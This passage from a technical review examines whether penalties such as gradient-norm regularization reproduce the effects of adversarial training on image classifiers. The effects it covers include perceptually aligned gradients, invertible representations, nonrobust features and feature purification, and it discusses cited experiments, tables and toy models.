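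Plain adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2019 that it lowered clean error on MNIST and that the benefit faded as the training set grew, as the complexity-control account predicts. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

These gains depend on the perturbations and how training uses them. In the same 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10, an extension of virtual adversarial training to unlabelled images had 83.2% clean accuracy at a radius of 8/255, against 95.2% for standard training. Robust self-training, which also fits an ordinary classifier's predictions on the unlabelled images, reached 91.8%. For small radii, it beat standard training at every sample size tested.

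Virtual adversarial training, AdvProp and SMART produced modest gains, all reported in 2019 or earlier. Current models learn from far more data, so regularization should help them less, and the same methods may not produce similar gains.

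## Learned representations: which effects penalties reproduce and which they do not

Adversarial training changes a network's learned representations as well as its accuracy. The network's input gradients look more like the image, its internal representations can be turned back into recognizable pictures, and its features often transfer better to new tasks. It also relies less on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. If adversarial training is just regularization, a suitable penalty should produce the same effects. There is fairly good evidence that penalties do this for gradients. Most experiments on the other effects compared adversarially trained networks only with standard ones, so it remains unclear whether penalties reproduce those effects.

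### Gradients that resemble the image

The input gradient of a standard image classifier looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that the gradient of an adversarially trained network looks much more like the image. Santurkar and colleagues then used such networks to generate pictures by repeatedly changing an image to raise the score of one class. The result resembled that class, whereas a standard network produced only a grainy version of the original.

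Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomized smoothing, which uses noise instead of attacks. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images, averaged its gradients over 20 noisy copies of each input, and moved images up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 towards a chosen class. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this typically changes each colour value by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images took on features of the chosen class, but those generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence, such as a "solar dish" that consisted of several overlapping dishes.

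Their evidence is visual and concerns the smoothed classifier. Averaging gradients over noise may itself make them look cleaner, so the underlying network may not have image-like gradients. However, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect the effect by deriving a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise.

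There is also evidence for penalties computed without noise or attacks. In the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, people more often saw the target digit in perturbations that fooled networks with a gradient penalty than in those that fooled undefended networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared methods more systematically, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing or $\ell_2$ adversarial training, each at many strengths. They compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to change an image to make it more typical of its class. With all three methods, the similarity rose as training strength increased, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell.

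This is good evidence that image-like gradients do not require adversarial training. It is weaker evidence that the three methods produce the same gradients, because the study compared trends without matching networks for robust accuracy. The study also measured similarity with another neural network, which only approximates human judgement.

### Why robustness might produce such gradients

Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that images lie near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all pixel values. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, but $x_2=0$ for every training example. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+3x_2$ then make identical predictions on the data. The second has gradient $(1,3)$, and 90% of its squared length comes from the off-manifold component, along which the data never vary. A penalty on the gradient's size can remove that component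 without worsening the fit, but removing the first component would make the predictions worse.

The same argument applies to images if the penalty removes sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images. The remaining gradient then points along changes that turn one plausible image into another. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, a model is robust mainly off the manifold of plausible images if and only if its gradients lie mainly along that manifold.

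The measurements fit this account. As training strength increased, networks first became less sensitive to noise off the manifold, while their sensitivity along it barely changed. At greater strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it. This loss of sensitivity also explains the peak in similarity, since an excessively robust network responds too little to changes that matter for the label.

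Part of the manifold may still be irrelevant to the label, such as the background behind an animal. In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network showed this pattern much more strongly. However, they acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training of deep networks must favour robustness off the manifold.

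### Gradient measurements on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues again provide the closest comparison, with a penalized transformer that came within five percentage points of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They measured how closely gradients follow the edges in an image, where neighbouring pixels differ most. The table gives average correlations over 10,000 validation images, on logarithmic scales. A saliency map records, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative of the class score across the three colour channels.

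| Training | Saliency map and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Measured by correlation with the edges, the penalty reproduces the effect completely. This measure is coarse, because two maps can each have a correlation of 0.56 with the edges and still be negatively correlated with each other. Such a large difference is unlikely here, since the example gradients from the two networks look alike.

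The loss surfaces were also similar at clean images. The gradient had an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.31 in both networks, and the largest curvature averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Over random perturbations within the attack radius, however, the penalized network departed from linearity more than twice as much as the adversarially trained one. The penalty thus matched adversarial training best at the clean images, where it was applied during training.

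Two other differences remained. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on most misclassified images and much smaller ones on the rest, but the penalized network had small gradients on many misclassified images too. The adversarially trained network's gradients were also sparser, with more values very close to zero, and almost all of this difference came from the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that green's special role in how cameras record images may be the cause, but they could not test this. Penalizing the green channel twice as strongly slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

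These differences are evidence against the claim that this penalty fully explains the adversarially trained network, but the networks compared were not equally robust. The comparison used the penalized network with the highest robust accuracy, which had a larger penalty weight than the main version. Its ratio of penalty to loss corresponds to a first-order attack radius of about 9.3/255, compared with 4/255 for adversarial training. A penalty this strong might itself suppress gradients on misclassified images. Measurements at several penalty strengths would show whether the differences persist.

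### Does alignment itself produce robustness?

For the last row of the table, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect in reverse by training a network so that the gradients of its class scores pointed in the same direction as the image's edge map, with no penalty on the gradients' size. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, where a standard network scores zero. This is about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

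They conclude that resemblance to the image is partly a cause of robustness, but their failed attempts suggest a narrower conclusion. When they aligned the saliency map instead, the trained network's maps followed the edges, but the network was not robust. The saliency map ignores the gradient's signs, and the network had learned gradients whose signs flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels. A gradient can therefore highlight the right parts of an image without making the network robust. The successful version may also have reduced the size of the gradients, even though its objective did not require it.

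Ganz, Kawar and Elad had earlier trained networks directly for image-like gradients and found significant robustness on several datasets (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022). According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the benefit on Tiny ImageNet was small.

Matching input gradients can also transfer robustness from one network to another. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) trained a student network on unperturbed images to match the input gradients of a robust teacher. The objective penalized the squared difference between the two networks' gradients and rewarded the student when a third network, trained to tell the gradients apart, failed to do so. In some cases, the student was almost as robust as a strong adversarially trained baseline, even when its architecture differed from the teacher's.

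This shows that gradients at clean images contain much of the information needed for robustness. But the teacher was itself trained adversarially, so the result does not show that a penalty can replace adversarial training. The teacher's gradients are small, so matching them includes something close to a gradient-norm penalty. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies students that learn from a robust teacher's predictions, and gives a theoretical explanation of why highly robust teachers can fail to make them more robust.

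### Feature inversion and transfer

Inverting a representation means searching for an image that produces a given set of internal activations. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues started from noise or an unrelated picture and adjusted the pixels until the activations in a network's last hidden layer matched those of a target image. The result looked like the target when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was a standard network, even though the activations matched in both cases.

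A small example shows why robustness could matter here. Suppose one activation equals $a+100b$, where $a$ is the strength of a visible shape and $b$ that of a faint pattern. To raise the activation by 1, gradient descent changes $b$ by about 0.01 and $a$ by only 0.0001, so the shape never appears. If robust training removes the dependence on $b$, gradient descent has to change $a$ by 1. A gradient penalty would also discourage the weight of 100, so it could plausibly make representations invertible too, but the original experiment does not test this.

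In a 2020 study, Salman and colleagues reused networks trained on ImageNet for 12 other image-classification tasks, either fitting only a new last layer or retraining the whole network. Adversarially trained networks usually did better on these tasks than standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Robustness can also transfer. Chan and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks with a new last layer on frozen robust features kept much of the original robustness.

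These experiments included no penalized networks, so they do not show that a penalty cannot reproduce either effect. The transformers of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues would be natural candidates for testing this, if their training strengths were adjusted to equalize robust accuracy.

### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested whether patterns that an attack can reverse are useful for classification. They used PGD to perturb each training image towards another class, then labelled it as that class, so a slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the real classes.

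They also used an adversarially trained network to construct images that kept mainly its robust features. A network given standard training on those images had some robustness, even though its training involved neither attacks nor a robustness penalty. This supports the view that robustness depends on which features a network uses. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the distinction between robust and nonrobust features to medical scans, where a robust classifier's saliency maps were more anatomically meaningful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples may not use predictive features at all.

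Only some penalties also remove fragile features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a standard example with one robust feature and many fragile ones. In one numerical version, the robust feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 fragile features equals 0.02 times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The $\ell_\infty$ attack radius is 0.04.

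| Linear classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean margin per unit of $\ell_2$ norm | Mean margin per unit of $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the robust feature | 95% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Averages the fragile features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2 | 0.02 |

A ridge penalty favours the fragile features because spreading small weights over many inputs keeps the $\ell_2$ norm low. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which uses the dual norm for this attack, favours the robust feature.

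Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a similar conflict in a two-layer convolutional network. A few patches of each image contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many contain a weak, fragile one. The network's activation function is cubic early in training, so a feature's influence on learning grows with the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. For example, one robust patch of strength 10 contributes 1,000, while 10,000 fragile patches of strength 1 contribute 10,000. The network therefore learns mainly the fragile feature under standard training. An attack that can change each strength by 1 reduces the robust sum to 729 and the fragile sum to zero, which gives the robust feature the advantage.

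Li and Li prove that adversarial training suppresses fragile features and strengthens robust ones in this model, and report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The result for standard training depends heavily on the assumption that the fragile features have the larger sum. The theory covers only adversarial and standard training, so it does not predict what a network would learn with a gradient penalty.

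Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the same effect in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Gorton and Lewis had found that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with an amplitude ratio of 30 to 1. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while standard training dropped none at two of those levels.

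The result is clear but unsurprising, since the attack was several times larger than a weak feature's maximum value. An ordinary weight penalty might have had the same effect. If a linear network reconstructs a single feature $x$ as $w^2x$ with a penalty $\lambda w^2$, the best weight is zero whenever $\lambda$ is at least twice the average of $x^2$. That average is 900 times as large for the strong features as for the weak ones, so a wide range of penalties would drop only the weak features. This calculation ignores interactions between features, but it shows why the experiment needs a penalized network for comparison.

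### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mostly leaves a network's features in place and cleans each of them slightly. Their model generates inputs as

$$x=Mz+\text{noise}.$$

The $d$ columns of $M$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $z$ holds their coefficients. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients are non-zero, and most of those are around $1/\sqrt k$ in size. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^\star z_j$, where all the $w_j^\star$ have similar sizes.

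They prove that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many units with weights of roughly the form

$$M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w_{j'}^\star M_{j'},$$

up to sign and scale. The first part detects one building block. The second, which they call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other block. It accumulates because its direction is slightly correlated with the label at every training step. A clean input contains few blocks, so it barely activates the mixture, and training has little reason to remove it. An attacker can add a little of every block at once.

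Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $k=50$ and every $w_j^\star$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with one unit per block. The mixture has length 0.5 and typically changes a unit's response to a clean input by about 0.005. An attack of length $\tau$ along the mixture changes the response of each of the roughly 50 active units by $0.5\tau$, all in the same harmful direction, so the output changes by about $25\tau$. The table compares this network with one that has no mixtures, for a clean output of size 1 and ignoring biases.

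| | With mixtures | Without mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm per unit | 1.25 | 1 |
| Length of the input gradient | 26 | 7 |
| Smallest successful $\ell_2$ attack | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Removing the mixtures lowers the squared weight norm by 20% but makes the network about 3.5 times as robust. Shrinking all the weights and biases by the same factor could lower the norm just as much without changing any of the network's decisions. Because both changes can reduce the weight norm equally, it cannot describe the gain in robustness.

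For large $d$, the theorems show that standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and a weight penalty. Continuing with adversarial training, using a single-step attack, then gives nearly perfect accuracy against every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to almost $1/\sqrt k$. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared norm.

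Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the corresponding neural tangent kernel cannot be robust on this task. Its robust error stays near 50% even at a far smaller $\ell_\infty$ radius than the trained network withstands. The exact formula for kernel machines holds for fixed features, but robustness on this task requires the features to change.

Deeper networks showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 0% to over 42%, while most units' weight vectors kept nearly the same direction. By contrast, in the accounts of Li and Li and of Elimadi, adversarial training suppresses whole features. Both processes could occur in real networks, since the theories assume different structures in the data.

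The theory rules out the weight penalty that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed, but not a penalty on the input gradient. In the example, the mixtures make the gradient almost four times as long, so a gradient penalty at clean inputs would discourage them. Their theorems do not address whether it would purify the features as thoroughly as adversarial training does.
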